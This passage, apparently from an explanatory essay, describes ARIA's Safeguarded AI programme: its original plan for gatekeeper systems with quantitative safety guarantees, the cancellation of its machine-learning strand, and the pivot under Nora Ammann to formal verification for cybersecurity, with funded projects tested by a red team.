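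Dalrymple's most ambitious hope was an international consensus to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. According to a simplified game-theory model in the plan, countries and companies might agree to this if, within 15 years, the work made it safe to release superhuman AI, and if the restricted systems provided more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

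In April 2025 nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). But that November ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon be able to do the work the programme had planned to train specialised models to do. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not end up selecting none.

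ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had hoped to offer a safer alternative to giving everyone access to general-purpose chat models. This plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available. ARIA concluded that the assumption was false, and a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from an AI that other people run without one.

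Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, took over as director and published a revised plan, also called *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to the tools, which are now meant to help large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann thinks an international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Power grids and other physical systems remain a later goal, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

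In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann argues for applying formal verification to cybersecurity. Repairing bugs one at a time leaves attackers time to exploit them, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs. The HACMS trials had already shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers. Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology. Dalrymple's favoured example in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires.

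Cybersecurity also needs a much simpler world model. A proof about a firewall requires a description of a processor and the data that reaches it, but not of storms or the habits of 50,000 households. ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of the threat. They don't include a failure to model the physical world, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right. But it delays the test that would have been most informative about his objection.

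ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code used on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks what they build. ARIA invites further proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

The work ARIA describes on physical systems is mostly preparation. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. It is now developing and testing tools with companies. The programme's 2024 plan set a much harder goal, a learned controller that outperforms existing methods and has proven limits on its risk.
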